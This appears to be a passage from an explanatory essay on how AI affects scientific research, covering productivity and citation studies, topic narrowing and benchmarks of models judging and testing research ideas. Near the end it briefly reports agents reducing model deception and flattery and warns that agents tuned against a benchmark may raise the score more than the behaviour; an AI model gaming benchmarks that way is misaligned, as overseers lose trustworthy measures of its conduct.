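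This shows that polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work, but not that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. Editors and reviewers have lost a rough but quick way to filter papers, so they have to read more closely just as more papers arrive. Code reviewers at firms that adopted agents are in a similar position. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality here, because papers from early 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review.

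Adopters also seem to read more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 246 million visits to arXiv papers around February 2023, when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing then opened books 26% more often and opened newer and less-cited work. Authors who adopted AI changed their citations in similar but small ways; for example, the work they cited was about four and a half months newer.

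A larger study links AI use to narrower research. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as others and received almost five times as many citations. But as a group, AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. To measure the range, they represented each paper's title and abstract as a list of 768 numbers and calculated how far the papers in a sample spread from their average.

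Language models are a minority of the AI in this study, which also includes older methods for finding patterns in data. The study counts a paper as using AI only if its title or abstract shows this. Hao and colleagues think the topics narrowed because researchers apply these methods where data are plentiful. A chatbot that finds unfamiliar papers doesn't have this limitation, so it could help individual researchers read more widely, but they could still all choose the same popular problems.

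### Why adopters look so productive

Prolific researchers are more likely to count as AI users even if AI doesn't increase their output. Suppose every paper has a 2% chance of using AI. Someone with 20 papers has a 33% chance of having used it at least once (1 − 0.98^20), while someone with two papers has a 4% chance. AI users would then publish far more than non-users, on average.

AI users may also have more funding, larger datasets or more ambition. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Kusumegi and colleagues followed the same authors over time, which better accounts for these differences. That may partly explain why they found much smaller gains, 36% to 60% instead of threefold, although the two studies also cover different kinds of AI.

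Even an accurate count of papers is a poor measure of knowledge. A researcher can split one result into three papers, join more projects as a minor co-author, or publish a result that nobody uses. A paper written only because AI made it easy may be a Cadillac task, as defined in the previous section. It may even have negative value if reviewers spend more time on it than readers gain from it.

In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth cites a comparison of speeding up science with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the jam. In research, the tollbooth could be peer review, laboratory time or the choice of which problem to study. Language models might help researchers choose problems if they could tell good ideas from bad ones.

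### Can models judge research ideas?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experts about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, which were about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

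When two of the researchers compared proposals for the same question, they initially preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They had about six minutes per proposal, and some disagreed because someone had misread the text. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

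The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

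Baig and colleagues found two sources of error. When two proposals appeared in the opposite order, the models' estimated chance that a given one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

That second error matters because researchers usually choose between several approaches to one question. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same test, it agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so when using a model to rank ideas, it is probably worth trying it without the question too.

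TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could in principle score badly because it judged better than the experts. There is little reason to think this happened, since the order of the proposals should not affect a good judge.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models with papers from 2026. The models had read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas. They chose many of the same tasks and general methods as researchers but rarely the same specific approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, especially on how likely they were to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas, not missed opportunities.

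The comparison favours people, though, because published papers describe ideas that somebody has already tried, and researchers rarely publish their failures. A fairer comparison would use the ideas that researchers had at the start of 2026, including those they later dropped.

### Testing ideas instead of judging them

Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret their results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip.

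Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and kept the best human attempt. They compared how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. In effect, its choice of experiments saved as much time as running the expert's experiments on a chip 2.3 times as fast.

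TASTE and *TasteVal* do not contradict each other, because judging an idea before anyone tests it is a different skill from planning the next experiment after seeing the last result. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and made sure that a score quickly showed whether an attempt had worked, but a researcher choosing a problem to work on for the next two years gets no such score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also let AI agents carry out their own ideas. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted. But Anthropic cautions that such benchmarks are only stand-ins for how models behave in the real world. An agent that tries many ideas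 against a benchmark may find one that improves the score more than the behaviour.

Faster prototyping could therefore replace some judgment about ideas, but the benefit depends on how good the extra ideas are. Suppose a researcher used to test 20 ideas a year, of which 10% were good. AI now lets them test 80 more, but only 2% of these are good because the researcher was already testing their most promising ideas. In a quick prototype test, 80% of good ideas pass, and so do 20% of bad ones.

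| Ideas tested | Good ideas among them | Ideas that pass | Good ideas that pass | Share of passing ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Next 80 | 1.6 | 17 | 1.3 | 8% |

The extra prototypes nearly double the number of good ideas that pass, from 1.6 to 2.9. But the researcher has 22 ideas to follow up instead of five, and if each needs a month of work, they can't pursue them all. They must judge which ones to pursue or run a second, more careful test. Testing more ideas helps most when the second test also takes little time and money, as in software, and least when it requires a clinical trial.

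None of these studies gave some researchers a way to build prototypes quickly, withheld it from others and compared the quality of the research that followed. Such a trial would have to run long enough to show which results held up, which takes years in many fields.

AI also makes experiments faster to code but not necessarily faster to run. If a test used to take eight hours to code and 24 to run, and coding now takes one hour, the total falls from 32 hours to 25. A researcher with one chip can then fit about 6.7 tests into a week instead of 5.3, and still has to choose carefully which ones to run.
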